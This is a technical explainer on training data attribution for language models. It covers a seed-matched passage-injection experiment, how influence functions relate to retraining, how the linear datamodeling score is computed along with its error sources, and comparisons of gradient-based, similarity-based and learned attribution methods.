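The four models with the same seed had identical weights until step 199, and training was deterministic afterwards. Two models that received different passages therefore differ only because of those 194 tokens, while a model and its twin differ because of the whole row. The experiment swaps text instead of removing it, so it is similar to leave-one-out retraining but not identical.

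#### The registered comparison

Before training any of the 32 models, Speck and Shepard registered one comparison, between the invented account and the true one. They had chosen the two passages so that the resulting changes to the batch's gradient differed in size by only 0.14%.

The outcome was the interpolation loss barrier between each finished model and its twin. To compute it, they mixed the two models' weights in 21 proportions and measured each mixture's loss on held-out text. The barrier is the largest rise in loss above a straight line between the two models' own losses. A low barrier suggests that both models are in the same region of good solutions.

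The average barrier was 0.153 for the invented account and 0.146 for the true one. The difference of 0.007 was not significant (p = 0.51), and it was in that direction in only three of the eight seeds. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032 or more. Loss on held-out text did not differ significantly either.

For comparison, the barrier between twins with different seeds averaged 4.93. For all three passages, the model was much closer to its twin than it would have been with a different seed.

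This result provides little evidence about attribution. The barrier measures how two whole models relate, and a passage could change the answer to one question without noticeably changing the barrier. The comparison also doesn't let us separate the effect of truth from that of familiarity, because only the true passage has a subject that occurs in the training data.

#### Effects on the passage itself

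A second test, which they added after seeing the registered result, comes closer to attribution. For each account, they compared the model that had seen it with the model that had seen the other account, and measured how much better the first predicted it. The table gives this advantage in nats, the natural-log units of the loss:

| Passage | Advantage 50 steps later | Advantage at the end | Smallest effect detectable at the end |
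|---|---|---|---|
| Invented account | 0.039 | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| True account | 0.044 | −0.009 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

After seeing a passage once, the model gave each token in it about 4% more probability on average. This early advantage appeared in all eight seeds for both passages, but it was no longer detectable by the end of training.

Loss on the batch at step 200 can't show learning from that batch, because the model computes it before the update. At that point, only the random characters differed detectably from the twin.

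The evidence that the effect faded is good for the invented account, because the experiment would probably have detected the original advantage of 0.039 if it had lasted. The evidence is weaker for the true account, because the original advantage of 0.044 was below the detection limit of 0.079. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.05 for the final effect of the true account, so its original advantage might have survived in full.

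Neither result shows that one passage has no lasting effect. An effect below the detection limit could remain, and the test covers only the model's predictions of the passage itself. Speck and Shepard also used only one model size and one injection point. The passage came early, so its effect had more than 9,000 further training steps in which to fade. The effect of a passage near the end of training would have fewer.

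Fading can also make attribution methods produce different results. TracIn measures effects during training, while leave-one-out compares finished models, so the two can differ for a passage that the model learns and then forgets, even if both calculations are exact.

#### What else changed when one row changed

The experiment also shows why fixing the seed doesn't isolate the effect of a document's content. Ten steps after the injection, the models' training loss differed from their twins' by less than 0.0001 on average. By step 300 the difference was about 0.01, and it then declined slowly. The random characters produced much the same curve as the two English passages, so most of this divergence had little to do with the passage's content.

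At the end of training, the largest difference between injected models and their twins was on a passage that the injected models had never seen. The difference was 0.052 nats, larger than either passage's early effect, and it had the same direction in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift shared by the injected models. The other 830 tokens of the prepared row, which the twins also never saw, might have contributed too. Someone who simply compared models trained with and without the row would have attributed this difference to the row, and could easily have misread it when looking for the effect of the passage.

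### The quantity that influence functions approximate

Even a noise-free leave-one-out test might be the wrong test for influence functions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that these methods accurately estimate a different quantity. They divide the gap between an influence score and a leave-one-out effect into five parts:

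| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the initial weights, but the influence formula describes a change from the trained weights |
| Proximity gap | The damping constant $\lambda$ acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights |
| Non-convergence gap | If training stopped early, further training would change the weights even without removing anything |
| Linearisation error | The formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the weight taken off the document |
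| Solver error | The calculation of the inverse curvature is approximate |

The first three arise because the attribution method estimates a different quantity from the one leave-one-out retraining measures. Only the last two are errors in the method's estimate. The first three accounted for most of the gap on tasks from image classification to language modelling. For a two-layer transformer, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

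Bae, Ng and colleagues introduced the proximal Bregman response function, against which Grosse and colleagues check their estimates, to leave out the first three gaps. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained weights, wherever training happened to stop. To find the response to giving document $z$ less weight, by an amount $\epsilon$, they solve

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

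Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to removing the document. In the first term, $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which for the usual cross-entropy loss measures how far the predicted probabilities on example $i$ have moved. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third penalises changes to the weights.

When $\epsilon$ is zero, the first and third terms are both zero at $\theta^s$, and neither can be negative. The trained weights are therefore optimal for this objective even if they were not optimal for the original loss. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, this supplies a condition that the standard derivation needs and that real networks violate. The curvature of the new objective at $\theta^s$ is $G+\lambda I$, so for small $\epsilon$ the solution moves by

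$$\theta(\epsilon)-\theta^s\approx\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$$

This is the damped influence function that Grosse and colleagues use. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence on a different object. That is true for an infinitesimal change in the document's weight, but estimating the effect of removing the whole document still introduces the linearisation error.

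To test the argument, Bae, Ng and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the data for each of five networks that classify MNIST digits. They compared the predicted changes in test loss with three measured ones. The table shows the Spearman correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
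|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence functions matched the new quantity much better than they matched retraining. With only 20 removals, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 are compatible with no relationship, and every correlation with retraining from the initial weights is inside that range. Some of this mismatch may be retraining noise, because the experiment apparently used one retraining run per removal. The results therefore don't show how much of the mismatch arises because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

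#### Consequences for judging influence scores

If the argument is right, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining doesn't show that the influence function was miscalculated. The proximal Bregman response is a better check on the calculation. Computing it means optimising further from the trained weights instead of retraining, and it can show whether an approximation such as EK-FAC has introduced large errors.

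Agreement with it is weaker evidence that the scores are useful. Its objective contains the same damping and starting point as the influence formula, so a correct calculation should agree with it closely. A user who asks whether the model would have given an answer without a certain document still wants to know what retraining without that document would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on the exact effect of retraining.

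The new quantity also can't serve as ground truth for comparing parameter-space and representation-space attribution. It would favour influence functions, because they estimate it and hidden-state similarity does not.

#### Later replies

Later work has returned to retraining as the target. Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, two of the researchers behind the 2022 argument, also worked on SOURCE, an attribution method designed to follow the training process more closely than influence functions do. Bae, Lin and colleagues describe influence functions as tenuously linked to the effect of removing data from a neural network, and they evaluate SOURCE by retraining without groups of examples.

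*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, including Grosse, 2025) treats retraining noise as part of what attribution should explain. Training on the same dataset can produce different models, so the paper defines a document's influence as the change in the whole distribution of outputs when it is left out of training. The expected leave-one-out effect is the change in the mean of this distribution. In one small regression problem, removing a certain example barely moved the mean prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A test based only on averages would rank that example low.

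Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even if the loss has more than one minimum. This connects influence functions to retraining, which the 2022 argument does not do. Under those assumptions, retraining remains a reasonable test if it compares distributions over many runs. The researchers check influence functions' predictions this way on small networks, where repeated training is feasible.

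## How does retraining on random subsets score an attribution method?

Retraining on random subsets tests whether attribution scores predict how a model's output changes when many documents, often half, are left out of its training data. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between the predicted outputs and the outputs of the retrained models.

The idea comes from *Datamodels* (2022), which fits a simple model to predict another model's output on a query from the set of examples that model was trained on. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test for any method that gives each document a score.

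### Calculating the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train $R$ models on each subset, with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query. The output can be the log-probability of the response or its margin.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents in it. This sum is the prediction.
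4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by average output, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every query and average the correlations.

If $\tau(z,q)$ is the attribution score of document $z$ and $\bar f_q(S_j)$ is the average output of the models trained on subset $S_j$, the score for one query is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\;\Big\{\bar f_q(S_j)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

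Step 2 takes nearly all the compute, but the same retrained models can be reused for every query and every attribution method. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 half-size subsets, or 500 training runs in total, and used 2,000 queries. At the speed of Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs, 500 runs would take about 100 days, assuming that training on half the data takes half the time.

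### An example with four subsets

Suppose the training data consist of six documents, and a method gives them these scores for one query, where positive means helpful:

| Document | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

We draw four subsets of three documents and train two models on each. The output is the log-probability of the response, so values closer to zero are better:

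| Subset | Sum of scores | First seed | Second seed | Average output | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 6 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D, F | 2 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, D | 4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| C, E, F | −2 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.3 | 4 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the LDS for this query is $1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$. If we had trained only the models with the first seed, the observed order would have matched the predicted order, and the LDS would have been 1.

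An LDS of 0.8 from four subsets is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders give 0.8 or more, so a method with random scores would reach that level one time in six. Even with 100 subsets, chance moves the correlation for a single query by about 0.1 in either direction. Averaging over queries reduces this error, but less than if the queries were independent, because they share the same retrained models.

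The LDS depends only on the differences between documents' scores. Every subset has the same size, so adding 10 to every document's score raises all the sums by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The LDS therefore can't be used to check whether a method correctly identifies a particular document as helpful or harmful. This suits representation-space methods, whose similarities are often all positive. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking either. Because the LDS is a rank correlation, it uses only the order, so *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), which attributes the output of image generators, overstates what it measures by describing it as a measure of how well scores predict the exact magnitude of a change.

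### The additivity assumption

Step 3 assumes, as most attribution methods do, that individual effects add up. Park and colleagues note that Shapley values have this property as an axiom, and that influence functions imply it because they use a first-order approximation. Nothing in the definition of hidden-state similarity implies that similarities should add up, so for that method the assumption comes from the test.

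Redundant documents show a drawback of the assumption. In the earlier example of two documents that name the author of *Middlemarch*, the loss rose by 3 only if both were missing. A random half of a large corpus contains both documents about a quarter of the time, only one about half the time, and neither about a quarter of the time. Averaged over these cases, each document lowers the loss by 1.5. A method that credits both documents therefore scores better on the LDS, but not on a leave-one-out test.

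Scores of 1.5 each still give wrong predictions for subsets that contain only one of the two. If nothing else affected the query, the Pearson correlation between predictions and outcomes would be 0.82, the highest any additive scores could achieve. A perfect LDS may therefore be impossible even without retraining noise.

With more copies, the test will usually miss the effect. A random half of the training data leaves out all of ten interchangeable documents about once in 1,000 draws, so an evaluation with 100 subsets would have a 90% chance of including no subset without them.

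In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) measured how much additive predictions miss. They trained small transformers on subsets of 24 groups of examples, in a reasoning task built so that some groups were interchangeable and others were useful only together. An additive model fitted to 1,024 subsets had a normalised squared error of 0.67 on new subsets, compared with 0.07 for the best model that allowed for interactions.

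They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on subsets of examples about sport and music. The additive model explained 58% of the variance in outcomes on new subsets. A single model with interactions explained 67%, and an average of several explained 73%. Adding only pairwise interactions gave 57%, no better than the additive model. Additivity was a much better approximation here than in the artificial task. The 27% of variance that the average left unexplained may include retraining noise, which no method can predict from the data alone.

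### Overall shifts and the top of the ranking

The LDS depends on every document's score, while users mostly look at the few documents with the highest scores. If effects are exactly additive and there is no noise, the Pearson version of the LDS equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects across the whole corpus. In that correlation, many small effects can outweigh a few large ones.

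For example, suppose ten documents each raise the log-probability of the response by 3, and another 10,000 each change it by 0.1, half upward and half downward. One method scores all 10,000 small effects correctly but gives the ten important documents a score of zero. Its Pearson correlation is 0.73. Another method scores the ten important documents correctly and gives all the others zero, but its correlation is slightly lower, at 0.69.

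Results for TRAK suggest that this gap between aggregate prediction and individual scores occurs in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Park and colleagues found that TRAK had an LDS comparable to that of datamodels, which fit additive scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. Yet the two methods' scores for individual training images had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.26, even after excluding images with zero datamodel weight. Some of this disagreement probably comes from estimation error in the datamodel scores.

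*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) faced a similar problem when testing whether influence scores stay stable across training runs. In addition to the correlation over all examples, it measured the overlap among the highest-scoring tenth, because highly influential examples matter most in practice.

### Removing the top-ranked documents

Another retraining test uses only the top of the ranking. For each query, researchers remove the $k$ documents that the method scores as most helpful, retrain the model, and measure how much worse the output gets. A method does well if removing its top $k$ documents worsens the output more than removing $k$ random ones.

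For classifiers, the outcome is often whether the prediction changes. Bae, Lin and colleagues take 100 test examples that the original model classifies correctly. For each one, they remove the top $k$ training examples, retrain with several seeds, and check whether the retrained models misclassify it on average. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) runs the same procedure, which it calls a brittleness test, on a small network with only 500 training examples.

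The name comes from *Datamodels*, which studied how fragile a model's predictions are. For 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, *Datamodels* estimated the smallest set of training images whose removal would change the prediction. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 training images was enough. Retraining without the estimated sets changed the prediction for more than 90% of the 300 test images, so most of the estimates are upper limits on the number of training images that must be removed.

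The removal test doesn't assume that effects are additive, because it doesn't add up the scores. It can therefore detect the joint effect of the two *Middlemarch* documents, but only if the method ranks both at the top. In the example with ten important documents, removing the ten that each method ranks highest would reveal the failure of the method that gave the important ones zero, despite its higher correlation.

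However, the test doesn't measure the ranking below $k$, the order within the top $k$, or whether the scores predict how large the damage will be. A large effect may also partly reflect general damage to the model, for instance if the removed documents were most of the examples in one format. Measuring the loss on unrelated queries too would help separate general damage from the effect on the target query.

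Training runs from the removal test are also harder to reuse across methods. Testing 100 queries with five seeds and one value of $k$ takes 500 runs, and another method needs 500 more because it removes different documents. An LDS evaluation can use the same 500 runs for all methods.

Researchers often save compute by removing documents for a whole group of queries at once. *ALinFiK* (2025) removed the 10% of a Wikipedia dataset that each method ranked as most valuable and retrained Llama 3.2 1B five times. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, was 19.660 with all the data. It rose to 19.679 after random removal and to 19.717 after removal by the best method. These differences are meaningful only if perplexity varied less than this across the five runs.

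### Three sources of error in the LDS

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) examines how far a measured LDS can be from the value it estimates. The paper separates three sources of error: retraining noise, randomness in the attribution scores, and the limited number of subsets.

#### Retraining noise

The target of the LDS is the expected output for each subset, averaged over all possible seeds. In practice, we have the average of $R$ models, which still contains some noise. This noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. It does add to the variance of the outputs, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The measured correlation is therefore too close to zero:

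$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise ratio, the variance between seeds divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. Vary and colleagues estimated it for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, for BERT on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), and for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles). The last two columns show what the formula does to a true correlation of 0.40:

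| Dataset | Noise ratio | Observed with one seed | Observed with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

For CIFAR-10 with five seeds, the calculation is $0.40/\sqrt{1+3.43/5}=0.31$. Using more subsets would make the estimate of 0.31 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.40.

The formula behind these values is exact only for Pearson's correlation and a single query, and the noise ratios are medians over queries. Vary and colleagues convert between Pearson's and Spearman's correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the Pearson and Spearman versions of the LDS differed by at most about 0.02, and the Gaussian assumption predicted the difference to within 0.006.

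The noise ratio also helps in interpreting low scores. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) includes a reference method called exact retraining, which predicts the output for each subset by training one model on it. By the same reasoning as above, a single retrained model on CIFAR-10 would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the expected output, and 0.37 with the average of five other models. An attribution method with an LDS of 0.37 in that setting would therefore predict as well as one retraining run.

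To correct for the noise, Vary and colleagues train at least two models per subset and measure the variance between their outputs. They divide this variance by $R$, subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs, and use the result to recompute the correlation. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds without the correction.

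According to the error bounds, halving the error takes about four times as many runs with the correction, compared with about eight times as many with plain averaging, even with the best split between seeds and subsets.

#### Randomness in the attribution scores

Attribution scores also vary, because they depend on which trained model the gradients come from and sometimes on a random projection. Averaging scores over several models, as TRAK does, usually raises the LDS.

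Vary and colleagues estimate this variation from the differences between a few sets of scores, then predict the LDS of a larger average. Predictions from two sets were mostly within 0.008 of the measured values. TRAK with a single model per set varied more, so on CIFAR-10 they needed five sets. Researchers can use these predictions to decide whether averaging more models is worth the compute.

#### Too few subsets

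Spearman's correlation from a small sample is biased as well as imprecise. If $\rho$ and $\tau_K$ are the true Spearman and Kendall correlations, the average error with $M$ subsets is $3(\tau_K-\rho)/(M+1)$. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero than Spearman's, so the bias is usually towards zero. Under the Gaussian assumption, a true Spearman correlation of 0.385 would average 0.31 with four subsets and 0.38 with 100. Averaging over more queries does not reduce this bias.

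Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho-3\,\hat\tau_K}{M-2}$$

In the four-subset example above, $\hat\rho$ is 0.8 and $\hat\tau_K$ is 0.67, so the corrected value is 1, even though the method put two subsets in the wrong order. The formula is right on average over many draws but can be wrong for a single query.

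On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96. With four subsets, its typical error was 3.2% of the value from all 300. The experiment averaged over 40 models per subset and 2,000 queries, so even four subsets required 160 training runs.

#### How much retraining the corrections save

Many published evaluations use five seeds, so Vary and colleagues also tried to reproduce the five-seed LDS from two seeds. Across the three datasets, this took one-fifth to one-half as many training runs for the same accuracy, so an evaluation that now takes 500 runs might take 100 to 250. This saving applies to reproducing the five-seed LDS, which is still biased by noise, and not to estimating the noise-free LDS.

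The outputs of all the retrained models are public, from 12,000 runs for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 each for QNLI and WikiText-2. Anyone can therefore compute a new attribution method's LDS on these datasets without retraining.

### Comparing scores from different papers

A difference in LDS between two papers may have little to do with the attribution methods. The number of seeds alone can account for a lot. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) trained three models on each of 64 subsets. Deng, Li and colleagues used 50 models in total, as did Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. The last column shows what a true correlation of 0.40 would become under each design if the noise ratio were that of CIFAR-10:

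| Evaluation | Subsets | Models per subset | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, Li and colleagues | 50 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 1 | 0.19 |
| *Intriguing Properties* | 64 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Park and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Bae, Lin and colleagues | 100 | 5 to 100 | 0.31 to 0.39 |

Comparisons within one paper are safer because all methods are tested on the same retrained models. For any one query, the noise shrinks every correlation by the same factor and leaves the order of the methods unchanged. That factor can differ between datasets, so an LDS of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on WikiText-2 could come from equally accurate methods. If a paper trained only one model per subset, readers can't correct its figures, because estimating the noise ratio requires at least two models per subset.

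LDS results can differ for reasons other than noise. For EK-FAC with GPT-2 on WikiText data, Quirke and colleagues report an LDS of 0.26, and Vary and colleagues report 0.46. Vary and colleagues averaged attribution scores from ten models and outputs from five seeds. With one new seed per subset, their LDS would be about 0.41 according to the formula. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the averaged attribution scores, the batch size (8 instead of 64) or the choice of queries.

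An attribution method's own settings also affect its LDS. Wang and colleagues varied the settings of several common methods while holding the evaluation fixed. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets. Using the model from the fifth pass through the data worked best for a small network on handwritten digits but poorly for an image classifier on photographs. A baseline may therefore have a low LDS because nobody tuned it for that dataset.

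Tuning adds computation because each setting has to be judged by its LDS. Park and colleagues set small TRAK scores to zero and chose the cut-off that gave the highest LDS on a set of trained models. *Daunce* (2025) applied a cut-off to the scores of every method it compared. A comparison is more informative if all methods get the same treatment, as in *Daunce*, and if the final score is computed on different models from those used for tuning.

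### Which language models have an LDS?

The language models in these LDS evaluations are small. Deng, Li and colleagues used a model with 10.7 million weights, trained on Shakespeare. Quirke, Wang, Vary and their colleagues all used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million. Researchers may have computed the score for larger models, but hundreds of training runs quickly become too expensive as models grow.

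Researchers have run removal tests on larger models because a single test can require only a few training runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and attributed its performance on biosecurity questions to that data. They then retrained it without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

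Heidari and colleagues showed with Qwen2-7B that subset retraining is possible at this size if the fine-tuning is short enough, although they measured explained variance instead of the LDS. In the experiments with GPT-2 and both seven-billion-weight models, only the fine-tuning data changed between runs, so the results don't show whether attribution scores can predict the effect of removing pretraining documents.

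## Which family better predicts what retraining does?

For fine-tuned language models, gradient scores predict the results of retraining better than ordinary similarity scores do. One comparison on pretraining found little difference between the two. If researchers first train the embedding model on retraining results, similarity scores improve a lot and can match or beat gradient scores.

### Gradients against ordinary similarity

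Sun and colleagues tested both families on the same retrained models when they evaluated AirRep, an encoder they trained to predict retraining results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets: Alpaca, Tulu, FLAN (66 language tasks) and SafeRLHF (safe and harmful responses). They then computed the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and averaged it over 6,520 queries for FLAN and 500 for each of the others.

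| Method | Family | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Parameter-space | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LESS | Parameter-space | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGra, larger setting | Parameter-space | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Hidden states, mean-pooled | Representation-space | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| GTE-Small embeddings | Representation-space | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
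| TF-IDF | Lexical | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| AirRep | Trained representation | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

On Alpaca, Tulu and FLAN, the gradient methods scored between 0.09 and 0.20. Hidden states and GTE-Small, an embedding model made for text search, scored 0.02 at most, which is hardly better than random. TF-IDF, which only matches words, scored higher than both.

SafeRLHF is the exception, since GTE-Small matched the best gradient method there. Half of its test queries are harmful and half are safe, so a method might predict much of the change in loss just by telling harmful training examples from safe ones. In a separate test, GTE-Small's top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the query 91% of the time, compared with 83% for LoGra.

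The gradient methods had a disadvantage in this comparison. For every dataset except FLAN, Sun and colleagues took the gradients from a model that had been fine-tuned on 100,000 UltraChat conversations but never on the documents being scored. TracIn and LESS also used one checkpoint instead of several. This makes AirRep's lead over the gradient methods less certain, but it doesn't weaken the finding that gradients beat ordinary similarity on three datasets.

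### How AirRep learns from retraining

AirRep starts from GTE-Small, which has 30 million weights, so the difference between their scores shows what training on retraining results adds. To get those results, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B 10,000 times, each time on 1,000 examples from FLAN or UltraChat. They divided the runs into 100 groups of 100, and all runs in a group shared one pool of 100,000 training examples and one set of 10,000 held-out examples.

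For each held-out example $x$, they subtract the group's average loss, divide by the variance and flip the sign. This gives every subset $S_i$ a label $r_i$, which is high if training on the subset helped. If $f_i$ is the score that the encoder gives the subset, the training objective is

$$-\sum_{i,j:\,r_i>r_j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(f_i-f_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The objective rewards the encoder for ordering two subsets as retraining did. Retraining noise makes some of these orders wrong, so the weight $w_{ij}$ is zero if the labels differ by less than 0.1. Otherwise it equals the difference, up to a maximum of 5.

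The score of a subset is not a plain sum. If $s_i$ is the inner product of the encoder's vectors for $x$ and document $z_i$, the subset scores

$$f(x,S)=\sum_i\alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

This attention pooling gives most of the weight to documents with strongly positive or negative scores. It can also represent redundancy, which a sum can't. If one document in a subset of 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score zero, the subset scores 9.6. If a second document also scores 10, the subset scores 9.8, whereas a sum would double from 10 to 20.

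Sun and colleagues measured how much each part of AirRep contributed to its average LDS. GTE-Small scored 0.08 before training. Training the encoder with ordinary averaging raised this to 0.20, and adding attention pooling raised it to 0.26. The 0.20 score is the fairer comparison with LoGra's 0.18, because both treat documents' effects as additive. Most of AirRep's lead over LoGra therefore comes from how it combines documents. Adding attention pooling to LoGra without further training improved its score only marginally.

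The jump from 0.08 to 0.20 also suggests why ordinary embeddings predict retraining poorly. A vector of 384 numbers can hold enough information to predict retraining about as well as LoGra's 18,432, but training for text search doesn't optimize an embedding model to capture that information.

#### The cost of training

Producing AirRep's labels took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training its encoder took another five hours on eight GPUs, for a total of about 200 GPU hours. In a smaller setting, LoGra can process about two million examples in 24 GPU hours. At that rate, LoGra could process about 17 million examples with the compute used to train AirRep.

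A lighter version of AirRep becomes worthwhile at far fewer examples than the full version. With labels from about 100,000 training examples instead of ten million, it outperforms the smaller LoGra setting, which has an average LDS of 0.14. Including training time, the two take equally long at about 475,000 examples, and the lighter AirRep is faster beyond that.

#### Transfer to other data and models

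AirRep's results on Alpaca, Tulu and SafeRLHF show that it transfers to datasets it was not trained on. On Tulu it only matched LoGra, so its benefit varies by dataset.

The encoder also transfers between language models. Sun and colleagues trained it on results from Qwen2.5-0.5B, then used it to predict the effects of retraining larger Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion weights. Its LDS was comparable to the best gradient methods' scores. For a LLaMA model with one billion weights, it beat LoGra even when LoGra used that model's own gradients.

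This transfer shows that different models respond to training data in similar ways. But it also reveals a limitation of AirRep and other external embedding models, which is that their rankings depend only on the text, not on the model they are supposed to explain.

### A comparison on pretraining

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, take a different approach, which imitates training on many subsets without training the language model again. They freeze the model and add a small steering operator for each subset. Let $o$ be the scores that the model gives each possible next token, and $h$ the activations at a chosen layer. The operator for subset $k$ changes the scores to

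$$\tilde o_k=o+B(h)\,a_k$$

$B$ is a small network that all subsets share, and $a_k$ is a matrix for subset $k$ alone. The three training objectives are to lower the loss on the subset's own examples, keep predictions on other examples close to the original model's, and encourage the effects of subsets to be additive.

For a new query, STRIDE applies each operator and records how much the loss falls. These falls form a vector $y$ with one entry per subset. The last step is to find document scores $w$ that explain them:

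$$\min_w\;\tfrac12\|y-Mw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The matrix $M$ records which documents belong to which subsets. With far fewer subsets than documents (1,000 against 11.4 million in the largest case), many different sets of scores fit equally well. The second term favours solutions in which most scores are zero. To see why this can work, suppose that only one of eight documents matters. Three subsets can then be enough to find it, because each document can belong to a different combination of subsets.

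This step assumes that only a few documents affect each query. It also leaves most documents tied at a score of zero. A solution of this kind normally has no more nonzero scores than there are subsets, so at most about 1,000 of 11.4 million documents would get a nonzero score.

#### Results

The test used four Nanochat models, pretrained on between 2.7 and 18.2 billion tokens of the Nemotron-ClimbMix corpus. Dagli and colleagues computed the LDS from 256 subsets and 500 queries. The last column gives the running time on one H100 GPU for the largest model, with extrapolated figures for LoGra and AirRep:

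| Method | 286M weights | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, mean-pooled | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 24 |
| TF-IDF | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 8 |
| GTE embeddings | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3 |
| LoGra | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 52 |
| AirRep | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | not run | 116 |
| STRIDE | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 10 |

LoGra, the only gradient method in this comparison, was slightly ahead of GTE on the three smaller models and slightly behind on the largest, so the clear lead that gradients had on fine-tuning data nearly disappears. This may be because a random sample of the web covers many subjects, so subject alone helps predict which documents matter, whereas format may matter more in an instruction dataset.

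It is unclear how well these figures represent actual retraining. Dagli and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they obtained the losses for the 256 subsets. They ran their experiments on a machine with a single H100. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the largest model 256 times on half of its data would take more than a year on that GPU.

STRIDE's accuracy also seems to vary a lot between queries. With 256 subsets, chance alone makes a query's correlation vary by about 0.06, and LoGra's reported spread is close to that on every model. STRIDE's spread rises from 0.07 on the smallest model to 0.13 on the largest, which suggests that it predicts some queries well and others hardly at all.

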